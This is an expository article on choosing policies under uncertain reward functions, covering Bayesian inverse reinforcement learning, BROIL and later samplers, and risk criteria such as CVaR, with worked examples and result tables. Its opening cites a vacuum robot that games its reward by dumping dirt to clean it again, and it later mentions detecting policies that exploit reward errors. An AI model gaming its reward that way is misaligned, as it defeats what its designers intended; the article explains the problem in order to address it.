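# Risk-aware optimisation over uncertain reward functions, from small problems to large ones

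## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to maximise a numerical reward. The reward function, the rule that assigns this reward, is usually somebody's attempt to write down what they want, and it often fails to capture that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

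One response is to treat the hand-written reward as a proxy for the intended one. It can then serve as evidence about what the person had in mind, as can their demonstrations and their comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Such evidence rarely identifies a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads at random to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. The agent therefore ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior. In practice this is often a list of a few thousand sampled candidates, or reward hypotheses, and the agent must choose a single policy for all of them.

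### States, policies and returns

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The problem is tabular if the states and actions are few enough to list.

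A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at successive steps, and their discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The return of a policy is the expected value of this sum over the random starting state, transitions and actions. Some authors instead drop the discount and stop after a fixed number of steps, but the argument below is the same.

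We can split the return into a part that depends on behaviour and a part that depends on the reward. The first part is the occupancy vector u, which has one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ of a visit. If γ = 0.9 and the agent stays in one state for ever, always taking the same action, its occupancy there is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it instead spends its first step in state A and then stays in state B for ever, A gets 1 and B gets the other 9.

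The return is the dot product u·r, which is the sum of each entry of u multiplied by the matching reward. With a reward of 5 in A and 1 in B, the second agent's return is 5 + 9 = 14. The return is linear in the reward, so raising B's reward by 1 raises the return by exactly 9, whatever the reward in A. The vector u depends only on the policy and the environment, not on the reward function.

Conversely, any non-negative vector that balances the discounted visits into and out of each state is the occupancy vector of some policy, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the entry for that state and action divided by the total for the state. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a vector u from a set that does not depend on the reward.

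Inferring a separate reward for every state and action is infeasible in a large problem, so most of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. In driving, the features might be the car's speed, the position of other cars and the terrain. If w is the vector of weights and μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy, the policy's expected return is w·μ. Uncertainty about the reward is then uncertainty about a small number of weights. The reward has to be linear only in the weights, so the features can be arbitrarily complex, as Brown and colleagues point out.

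### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Now let the reward be uncertain, and write R for the random reward vector that the posterior describes. The obvious thing for the agent to do is to maximise its expected return, averaging over the posterior as well as over chance in the environment. But u does not depend on R, so it comes out of the average:

E[u·R] = u·E[R]

The right-hand side is the same policy's return under the posterior mean reward function. So an agent that maximises expected return across ten thousand reward hypotheses picks the same policy as one that averages them into a single reward function and maximises that. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if one is nearly certain and the other includes reward functions under which that policy's results range from excellent to disastrous.

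Ramachandran and Amir prove this in a few lines, and they add a twist. They measure a policy by its loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward, and show that planning for the mean reward minimises the expected loss too. The reason is simple: the best achievable return under each hypothesis does not depend on what the agent chooses, so subtracting it cannot change the ranking. (They state the theorem for any p-norm of the losses across starting states. The proof really only settles the plain sum. Other norms are not linear in the losses, and with those the spread of the posterior can matter after all.)

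The mean reward is an average over reward functions. Averaging the weights gives the same result when the reward is linear in them. When the reward is a neural network, averaging the parameters generally gives a different result, so one has to average the sampled networks' outputs instead.

The result assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward, a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make explicit in their work on cooperative learning. They split a task into a learning phase, in which a human and a robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and observes nothing further about the reward. In the deployment phase, the robot's best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. That policy may not be best in the learning phase, because the robot's observations can still change the mean.

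In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform distribution over θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At the prior mean of ½, it makes 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50. Suppose instead that it first watches the human make two items, and that the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, two paperclips when θ is above ⅔, and one of each in between. After seeing two staples, the robot has a mean of ⅙ and makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75. Averaged over the three possible demonstrations, its expected reward is about 66.7. The demonstration raises the expected reward by nearly 17, entirely because it shifts the robot's mean before the robot has to choose what to make.

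The effect changes what the human should do. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone would make two staples. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

Uncertainty about the reward can matter only if the agent can still learn or aims at something other than the expected return. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". They plan with a risk criterion instead, which scores a policy by more than its average across the hypotheses, for instance by how it does under the worst of them.

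### A detour and a shortcut

Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal. The detour runs over familiar ground and returns 6 under every reward hypothesis. The shortcut crosses a patch that the evidence about the reward doesn't cover. The patch is harmless under hypothesis H1, which has probability 0.9, but crossing it reduces the return by 30 under H2, which has probability 0.1.

| Route | Return under H1 (probability 0.9) | Return under H2 (probability 0.1) | Mean return |
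|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | 7 |

A risk-neutral agent maximises the mean reward, so it takes the shortcut. It acts as it would if it knew for certain that the penalty for crossing the patch was 3, although neither hypothesis gives that figure. It would keep taking the shortcut until the probability of H2 rose above 4/30, or about 13%.

Choosing the policy with the higher mean return is not obviously a mistake. If the returns measure everything at stake and the probabilities are right, 7 is better than 6, and an agent that takes the detour needs a reason to give up 1 unit of expected return. That reason has to come from the stakes or from doubts about the numbers. Brown and colleagues appeal to the stakes. They say that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on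 the floor has much less need for caution. One could fairly reply that a well-chosen reward function would already penalise a crash heavily enough for the mean to account for it, but the problem began with reward functions that people had not chosen well. Someone who doubts that −20 is the right figure for H2, or that 0.1 is the right probability, has a reason to want a safety margin, which maximising the mean does not provide.

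Suppose the agent could ask the designer about the patch before setting off, at no loss of reward, and always got a true answer. It would take the shortcut under H1 and the detour under H2, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. This is 2.6 more than it can expect without asking, a gain larger than the difference in expected return between the two routes. When asking is easy, it may well work better than any cautious policy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. Risk criteria are useful when the agent cannot ask or has finished asking.

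### Two kinds of risk

The shortcut is risky even if nothing about the journey is random. If H1 is true, the agent gets 10 every time it crosses, and if H2 is true, it gets −20 every time. This is epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing the true reward function. Aleatoric risk comes from chance in the environment. For example, a wheel might slip or a gust of wind might push the robot off its path, so the same policy earns different amounts on different runs even when the reward function is known.

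Suppose a second shortcut has a known reward function, but the ground gives way on one crossing in ten. The reward is 10 when the ground holds and −20 when it gives way, so the mean is also 7. Over a thousand crossings, the second shortcut's total reward is close to 7,000 because good and bad luck average out, while the first shortcut's total is either 10,000 or −20,000. Repetition reduces epistemic risk only if the agent learns from it, which an agent that sees only states, and never the true reward, cannot do.

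Most work on risk-averse reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and guards against bad luck or uncertain transition probabilities. If such a method uses the posterior mean as the reward, the shortcut returns exactly 7 every time, so there is no variation to penalise. Other work learns from risk-averse experts and tries to match their attitude to risk, but Brown and colleagues note that it too concerns aleatoric risk, and they see no obvious way to adapt it to uncertainty about the reward function.

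### From worst-case learning to PG-BROIL

The first methods for planning with an uncertain reward did not use probabilities. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) describes a game in which an apprentice picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward's feature weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one. The apprentice tries to maximise the worst-case value of its return minus that of an expert it has watched. Because the apprentice could match the expert by copying it, the solution is at least as good as the expert under every permitted reward, up to estimation error, and can be much better if the expert is poor. In 2008 Syed and colleagues reformulated the problem as a linear program over occupancy vectors and solved it up to a hundred times faster.

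A related approach measures regret against the best policy for each reward function. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the running example, the detour's maximum regret is 4, if H1 is true, and the shortcut's is 26, if H2 is true, so this rule selects the detour over the shortcut.

These methods all ignore how likely the bad case is. They would send the agent on the detour even if H2 had a probability of one in a billion, as long as H2 stayed on the list. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) introduced probabilities at the inference stage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed a posterior over the intended reward from the proxy that a designer had written, drew samples from it, and then planned for the worst sample. Their simulated robot learned to avoid lava that its designer had forgotten to mention.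 They acknowledged the drawback that such a robot will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

BROIL (Brown and colleagues, 2020) was a response to that excess of caution. It maximises a weighted combination of the mean return and the average return over the worst few per cent of the posterior, so a user can choose any balance between risk-neutral planning and planning only for the tail. It finds the policy by linear programming, which requires a tabular problem and known transition probabilities. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) kept the objective but replaced the linear program with gradient steps on a parameterised policy. Their version, PG-BROIL, handles continuous states and actions, and it learns from trial runs in the environment without needing to know the transition probabilities.

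## Inferring a distribution over reward functions

BROIL and PG-BROIL take a list of sampled reward functions as input. Producing that list can require far more computation than planning with it, and for years this limited Bayesian methods to problems with a few hand-picked reward features.

The starting point is Bayes' rule. If R is a reward hypothesis and D is the evidence, then

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

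P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any evidence. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person whose true reward is R would have produced D. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the omitted constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The likelihood is a model of a person, so its form depends on whether that person gave demonstrations, a written reward function or comparisons. It also determines how much computation inference takes, because most such models require the agent to work out how best to behave under R.

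### Demonstrations

In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence is a list of states and the action that an expert chose in each. To judge those choices under a hypothesis R, the agent needs the optimal action values. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for R. The probability that the expert picks a is a softmax of these values, which Brown and colleagues write for BROIL as

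P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Transition probabilities also affect which states the expert visits, but they are the same under every reward hypothesis, so they cancel.

The parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. Suppose that going left is worth 1.0 and going right 0.8 under hypothesis A, and that these values are swapped under hypothesis B. The expert goes left. With β = 10, the probability of that choice is 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4. With β = 1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, which multiplies the odds by only 1.2. After three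 such choices, the odds have been multiplied by about 400 with β = 10 and by 1.8 with β = 1.

A value of β means nothing without a scale for the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Brown and colleagues therefore rescale each vector of feature weights to length one, and they set β to 10. In their gridworld this leaves room for hypotheses under which the demonstrator made the odd mistake, and their most cautious policy departs from the demonstration in one state. With a much larger β, that policy copies every demonstrated action. (They also say that they tried a range of values and got very similar results, so the effect was presumably confined to details like this one.)

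Even a perfectly reliable expert's demonstrations leave some rewards uncertain. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with nine states. The episode ends at a goal with a reward of 10, and a hazard with a reward of −30 lies on the direct route to it. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior is concentrated near the true reward for most states, but for the goal it includes both positive and mildly negative values. An expert who heads for the goal may want the reward there, or may only want to end the episode to avoid negative rewards elsewhere. The samples with a negative reward at the goal also have negative rewards in other states, so a separate range for each state would misrepresent the posterior.

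### One planning problem per proposal

The posterior rarely has a formula that one can sample from directly. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. BROIL's version repeats four steps:

1. Add normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the current feature weights and rescale the result to length one.
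2. Solve the MDP for this proposed reward function to find its optimal action values.
3. Multiply the likelihood by the prior, and divide by the same product for the current weights.
4. Move to the proposal with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above one. Otherwise stay put and record the current weights again.

The third step uses only a ratio, so the unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels and need not be computed. The second step takes the most computation because it requires solving a complete planning problem to evaluate each proposal.

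Brown and colleagues discard the first 500 steps, in which the walk may still reflect its arbitrary starting point. They then thin the chain, because neighbouring samples resemble each other. If they keep one sample in five, the 2,000 samples in their experiment require solving 500 + 5 × 2,000 = 10,500 MDPs. Their appendix says that they "skip every 5th sample", which literally means keeping four in five and solving about 3,000, but keeping one in five is more common and reduces the correlation more. They tuned the step size so that the chain accepted about 40% of proposals, so either way more than half of the MDPs were solved for reward functions that the chain rejected. BROIL then solves a single linear program.

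This is practical when an MDP takes a fraction of a second to solve. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that training a policy for one reward function can take hours or days on Atari video games, where an agent works from screen images. At one hour each, 10,500 solutions would take more than 14 months, and a single chain cannot be split across machines because each proposal starts from the outcome of the last.

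### A written reward function as evidence

Inverse reward design applies Bayes' rule to a hand-written reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a proxy reward that works well there. A proxy is more likely the better its training behaviour scores under the true reward, regardless of how closely the two functions' values match.

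Let w be the true feature weights and v the weights that the designer wrote down. Let φ(v) be the feature totals that the robot can expect in the training environment if it optimises v. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ(v), and the likelihood is

P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v′)) dv′

The integral runs over every proxy v′ the designer could have written. β has the same role as before, but now measures the designer's skill at writing reward functions.

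The formula shows why a robot should distrust its proxy on unfamiliar ground. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of φ is zero for every proxy. The true weight on lava then multiplies zero in the numerator and in every part of Z(w), so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is exactly its prior. Similarly, if two sensors always agree in training, the evidence constrains the sum of their weights but not how the sum divides between them. In the detour and shortcut example, the evidence didn't cover the patch, so the 10% probability of H2 could only have come from the prior. The agent's caution about such a patch therefore depends on an assumption that somebody made before seeing any data.

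The normalising constant Z(w) is hard to compute, but the inference goes wrong without it. Suppose the designer has only two possible proxies. The observed one sends the robot round by a dirt path, and the other sends it across the grass. Under one candidate for the true reward, the dirt path is worth 2 and the grass 1. Under a second candidate, both are worth 10. With β = 1 and no normalising constant, the second candidate scores about 3,000 times higher than the first, because it assigns high rewards to everything. With the constant, the probability of the designer's choice is 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. This is sensible, because a designer who valued both routes equally would have had no reason to prefer the dirt path.

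Statisticians call this kind of problem "doubly intractable" because the posterior and the likelihood each have an unknown normalising constant. MCMC cancels the posterior's constant by taking ratios, but the likelihood's constant, Z(w), changes with w and so does not cancel. Z(w) is a sum over every possible proxy, and each term requires solving a separate planning problem to find φ(v′). With demonstrations, the corresponding sum covers only a handful of actions, whose values the agent already has from solving the MDP.

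### Approximating the constant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two substitutes for Z(w). One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies v₁, v₂, and so on:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φ(vᵢ))

(The published formula lacks the exponential in the first term, apparently through a misprint.) The robot's behaviour under each sampled proxy doesn't depend on w, so one can solve those planning problems once and reuse the results for every candidate. The first term represents the robot's behaviour if the designer had written down w itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added it because it helped in practice, probably because a small sample can easily miss the behaviour that suits w best, which contributes most to the sum. Including this term requires solving one more planning problem for each candidate.

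The other substitute borrows from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models a demonstrator as choosing each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. It replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories ξ in the training environment, raised to the power β:

P(w | v) ∝ [exp(w·φ(v)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β · P(w)

The expression in square brackets is the likelihood of one demonstration whose feature totals are φ(v). Raising it to the power β gives the likelihood of β such demonstrations. In effect, the robot computes how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as β identical demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

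The approximation models the designer somewhat less accurately than the exact model does. It compares the chosen proxy's behaviour with every possible trajectory, including ones that no proxy would make the robot follow, instead of comparing the proxy with other proxies. However, it doesn't require sampling proxies, and in a small gridworld a standard dynamic program can compute the integral for each candidate.

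The approximation also shows that the posterior's width depends strongly on β. Raising β from 10 to 100 is equivalent to having ten times as many demonstrations, which narrows a typical posterior by a factor of about three in the directions that the training environment tests, even though the designer still supplied only one reward function. Any method that plans for the worst few per cent of the posterior is sensitive to this width, which the user sets largely by hand through the choice of β.

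Neither version depends on the zero point of the features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant vector to the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. This is harmless for inference but causes problems when planning against the worst hypothesis. They name planning and the restriction to linear rewards as the bottlenecks in their method, and acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors that their model doesn't represent.

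*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extends the model to several environments, with the designer writing a separate proxy for each. The method assumes that the designer bases each proxy only on the true reward and that proxy's environment, so the posterior uses the product of the likelihoods. Each environment has its own normalising constant, which Ratner and colleagues estimate from sampled proxies, so the number of planning problems grows with the number of environments.

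The largest problem in Ratner and colleagues' study was a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a person, a vase and a table, and its reward had only four weights. Across this task and a gridworld, people who wrote a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than when they wrote a single reward for all the environments. The resulting behaviour in new environments also had 69.8% less regret (shortfall in true reward). Some of this advantage could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. That helped, but separate rewards still did better. However, the participants were copying a trajectory shown on the screen, so they did not have to decide what the robot should do.

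A follow-up experiment suggests when a posterior will be narrow. In some environments many different reward functions lead to the desired trajectory, and in others only a few do. Designers found the first kind easier, but the rewards inferred from the second kind generalised better, because fewer wrong reward functions fitted the evidence. Ratner and colleagues planned with the posterior mean throughout, so they did not test risk-averse planning.

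### Rankings in place of demonstrations

The expense in all of these models comes from asking what optimal behaviour would look like. A comparison between two recorded trajectories avoids that question. In Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues start from a set of demonstrations and some judgements that one is better than another. Under a hypothesis R, the probability that a person ranks trajectory j above trajectory i is

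exp(β R(τⱼ)) / (exp(β R(τᵢ)) + exp(β R(τⱼ)))

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If R gives the preferred trajectory 15 points and the other 12, the probability is 0.95 at β = 1. The computer only has to add up rewards along trajectories that it already has. It never solves an MDP during inference, and it doesn't need access to the environment.

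That removes the planning, but a reward function that reads screen images is a neural network with far too many parameters for MCMC to sample efficiently. Brown and colleagues therefore train the network first, using the ranked demonstrations and some auxiliary prediction tasks, and then freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen layers output a short list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program adds up the features along each demonstration once, in advance, so testing a proposed set of weights takes only one dot product per demonstration and a little arithmetic. Bayesian REX generates 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop.

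Bayesian REX learned to play Atari games without seeing the score, and Brown and colleagues report results competitive with or better than leading methods that infer only a single reward function. The samples can also be used to compare finished policies. Running a policy gives an estimate of its feature totals, and multiplying these by each sampled weight vector gives a distribution of returns. Brown and colleagues use these distributions to rank policies by risk and detect those that exploit errors in the learned reward.

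This speed has drawbacks. Someone has to supply the rankings, though they can sometimes be generated automatically, by recording a learner as it improves or by adding noise to a demonstration. A more serious drawback is that the posterior covers only the last layer. If the frozen features fail to separate two situations that the person would judge very differently, all 100,000 samples give both situations the same reward, and the posterior shows no uncertainty about the difference. Bayesian REX removes reinforcement learning from the inner loop of inference, but the agent still needs it afterwards to find a policy.

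### Working backwards from action values

Where demonstrations are all there is, the softmax likelihood still needs optimal action values. Getting them from a reward function is slow, but the reverse calculation is quick. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later, gives

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s′, b)]

where s′ is the next state. With γ = 0.9, if an action is worth 10 and the best action in the next state is worth 8, the reward must be 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Bajgar and colleagues exploit this in a method called ValueWalk. They run the random walk over action values and calculate the matching rewards at each step. The action values go into the likelihood and the rewards into the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, although leaving it out made little difference in practice.

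Because each step is now simple and differentiable, ValueWalk can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the gradient of the posterior to make long moves with a high chance of acceptance. To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues added gradients to the original sampler, PolicyWalk, as well. They measured the seconds needed for each effective sample, that is, for the equivalent of one independent draw:

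| Sampler | Gridworld of 9 states | Gridworld of 36 states | Gridworld of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, gradients make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and switching to action values makes sampling another 24 times faster. Two thousand effective samples would take nearly six days with PolicyWalk and 26 minutes with ValueWalk. On the smallest grid, the two methods' posteriors did not differ significantly in statistical tests. These grids are hard for PolicyWalk because the number of unknown rewards grows with the number of states. It should do better on a reward with four feature weights, like the one for the robot arm.

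A continuous problem has infinitely many action values, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates them. Bajgar and colleagues applied it to three standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than its competitors, but it took between 2 and 19 hours, while the main rival method took one to five minutes. To match that rival's set-up, the experiments used no model of the environment and estimated each reward from the single next state recorded in the data. That estimate is crude unless the environment is deterministic, and it is unavailable for actions that the data don't include.

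### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, is a faster alternative that uses variational inference. It takes a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Neural-network software handles this kind of optimisation well, and the method needs no random walk.

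As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, AVRIL trains one network to output a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second to output action values. A penalty pushes the two to satisfy the Bellman equation. This avoids solving MDPs, but the second network gives only a single estimate of the action values, and tying the rewards to that estimate makes them look far more certain than they are. In the nine-state gridworld, the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. This was partly because AVRIL had no model of the environment, a handicap that Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge.

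*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the variational approach with ValueWalk's reversal. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution over the optimal action values. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of coordinates, and state-action pairs with nearby coordinates get highly correlated values. The correlations are essential because the softmax likelihood depends only on differences between action values, so all the values in a state can rise or fall together without making the demonstrations any less likely.

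The Bellman equation then turns this distribution into one over rewards. The equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable that has approximately the right mean and variance, using a method from 1961 that takes the actions one at a time. QVIRL also approximates the average of the softmax over uncertain action values, because that average has no known formula. Training balances making the demonstrations likely against keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

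With these shortcuts, QVIRL can learn from raw pixels. Given 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 on Atari Pong and 701 on Atari Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, and the differences are within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues say that no earlier Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning had trained from pixels. Their claim applies to learning from demonstrated actions, since Bayesian REX had already inferred rewards from Atari images using rankings.

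Scaling up weakens the link to Bayes' rule. In a tabular problem, the rule fixes the balance between fitting the demonstrations and staying close to the prior. In a continuous one, QVIRL evaluates the prior only on batches of sampled states and the user has to choose a weight for it, so the width of the posterior depends partly on a tuning parameter. QVIRL also trains its uncertainty estimates only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding trajectories from sources other than the expert. Ensembles, which train several networks and compare their outputs, are a less demanding substitute that is common for the reward models used with language models.

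### Checking the probabilities

A posterior is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Checking this requires knowing the true reward, and Bajgar and colleagues did so on 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, each with five demonstrations of five steps. The intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of states for ValueWalk, whose samples served as the reference, 90.1% for QVIRL and 52.1% for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues had tuned AVRIL's penalty on separate gridworlds to bring AVRIL as close as possible to the reference. They developed a competing method, but the gap is large enough that a poor choice of setting is unlikely to explain it.

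The simulated experts chose their actions by the same softmax rule that the methods assume, so coverage near 90% shows that QVIRL approximates the Bayesian answer well, but not that a real person's reward would fall inside the interval nine times in ten. On the larger problems, the experiments tested only how well each method predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations, not the reward intervals.

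Risk-averse planning makes a further demand, which is that the bad tail of the posterior be right. Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies from each method's posterior, one for the mean return and one for the average over the worst 10% of reward hypotheses. They then scored the policies under the true reward and under ValueWalk's reference posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward:

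| Posterior and aim of the policy | True reward | Mean over reference posterior | Worst 10% of reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, planning for the tail lowered mean return by nearly 17 points and improved the tail by 0.7, well within the margin of error. QVIRL's intervals were accurate for individual states, but a policy's return adds up rewards from many states, and its tail depends on how the errors in those states are correlated. Bajgar and colleagues likewise conclude that QVIRL captures the tail less faithfully than the mean. AVRIL's posterior, by contrast, was so poor that planning for the mean did worse than acting at random,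 and planning for the tail recovered much of the loss.

The same experiment shows that a risk criterion can rule out even the best policy when evidence is limited. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. The best policy for the true reward passes through some of the other states, where the posterior still allows for large negative rewards. This policy averages −4.1 over the worst 10% of the reference posterior, so an agent that planned for those cases would reject it.

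## Risk criteria and the choices they lead to

A risk criterion combines a policy's returns under all the reward hypotheses into a single score. Let X be the return of a policy under a reward function drawn at random from the posterior. For the detour, X is always 6. For the shortcut, X is 10 under H1 (probability 0.9) and −20 under H2 (probability 0.1). The shortcut has the higher mean, 7 against 6, but other criteria score the shortcut anywhere from −20 to 10, and a small change in a setting the user picks by hand can reverse the ranking.

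Most of these criteria come from finance, where authors tend to measure risk as a loss, or as the capital needed to cover one. Here, as in BROIL, a score is a return, so higher is better, except for regret, where lower is better.

### Worst case and minimax regret

The worst-case criterion scores a policy by its lowest return under any hypothesis on the list, which is 6 for the detour and −20 for the shortcut. Minimax regret also favours the detour, whose largest shortfall from the best policy for each hypothesis is 4, against 26 for the shortcut. (The "baseline regret" in BROIL is a different quantity. It is the policy's return minus that of a fixed reference policy, so higher is better.)

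Under minimax regret, the agent can improve on the detour by tossing a weighted coin. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its regret is 4(1 − p) under H1 and 26p under H2. Both are about 3.47 at p = 4/30, and any other p makes one of them larger. The coin doesn't help under the worst-case criterion, because the return under H2 is 6 − 26p, which is highest at p = 0.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding a terrible option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third route returns 40 under H1 and −1,000 under H2, for a mean of −64. The best return under H1 is now 40, so the detour's regret there rises to 34 and the shortcut's to 30. The shortcut's regret under H2 is still 26. An agent that must pick one route without randomising therefore switches from the detour to the shortcut, although the returns of both are unchanged.

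### Value at risk

Neither of these criteria uses the probabilities. Value at risk (VaR) does, but only to decide where to cut the distribution:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}

This is the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least α. At α = 0.95, it is the 5% quantile.

The shortcut returns at least 10 with a probability of exactly 0.9, so its VaR at α = 0.9 is 10, and it beats the detour. Its VaR would still be 10 if the loss under H2 were 20 million instead of 20. But it drops to −20 if α rises to 0.91 or the probability of H2 rises from 10% to 11%. Few people could justify a choice of α or a posterior probability to within one percentage point.

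### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% of the posterior is H2, so the shortcut scores −20. At α = 0.8, the worst 20% includes all of H2 and an equal probability mass from H1, so the shortcut scores (−20 + 10)/2 = −5.

Textbooks often define CVaR as E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]], the mean of the outcomes no better than the VaR. This works for continuous distributions but not for lists of samples. The shortcut's VaR is 10 at both levels and its return never exceeds 10, so this definition averages all its outcomes and gives 7. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* gives the general definition, a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the outcomes worse than it. For the shortcut at α = 0.8, each gets half the weight.

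Brown and colleagues therefore use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which is valid for any distribution:

CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

Here σ is a trial threshold, and (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the return X falls below it, or zero if it doesn't. For the shortcut at α = 0.8, setting σ = 10 gives a shortfall of 0 under H1 and 30 under H2, which averages 3. Dividing by 1 − α = 0.2 gives 15, and subtracting that from σ gives −5. The same calculation gives −10 for σ = 0 and −45 for σ = 20.

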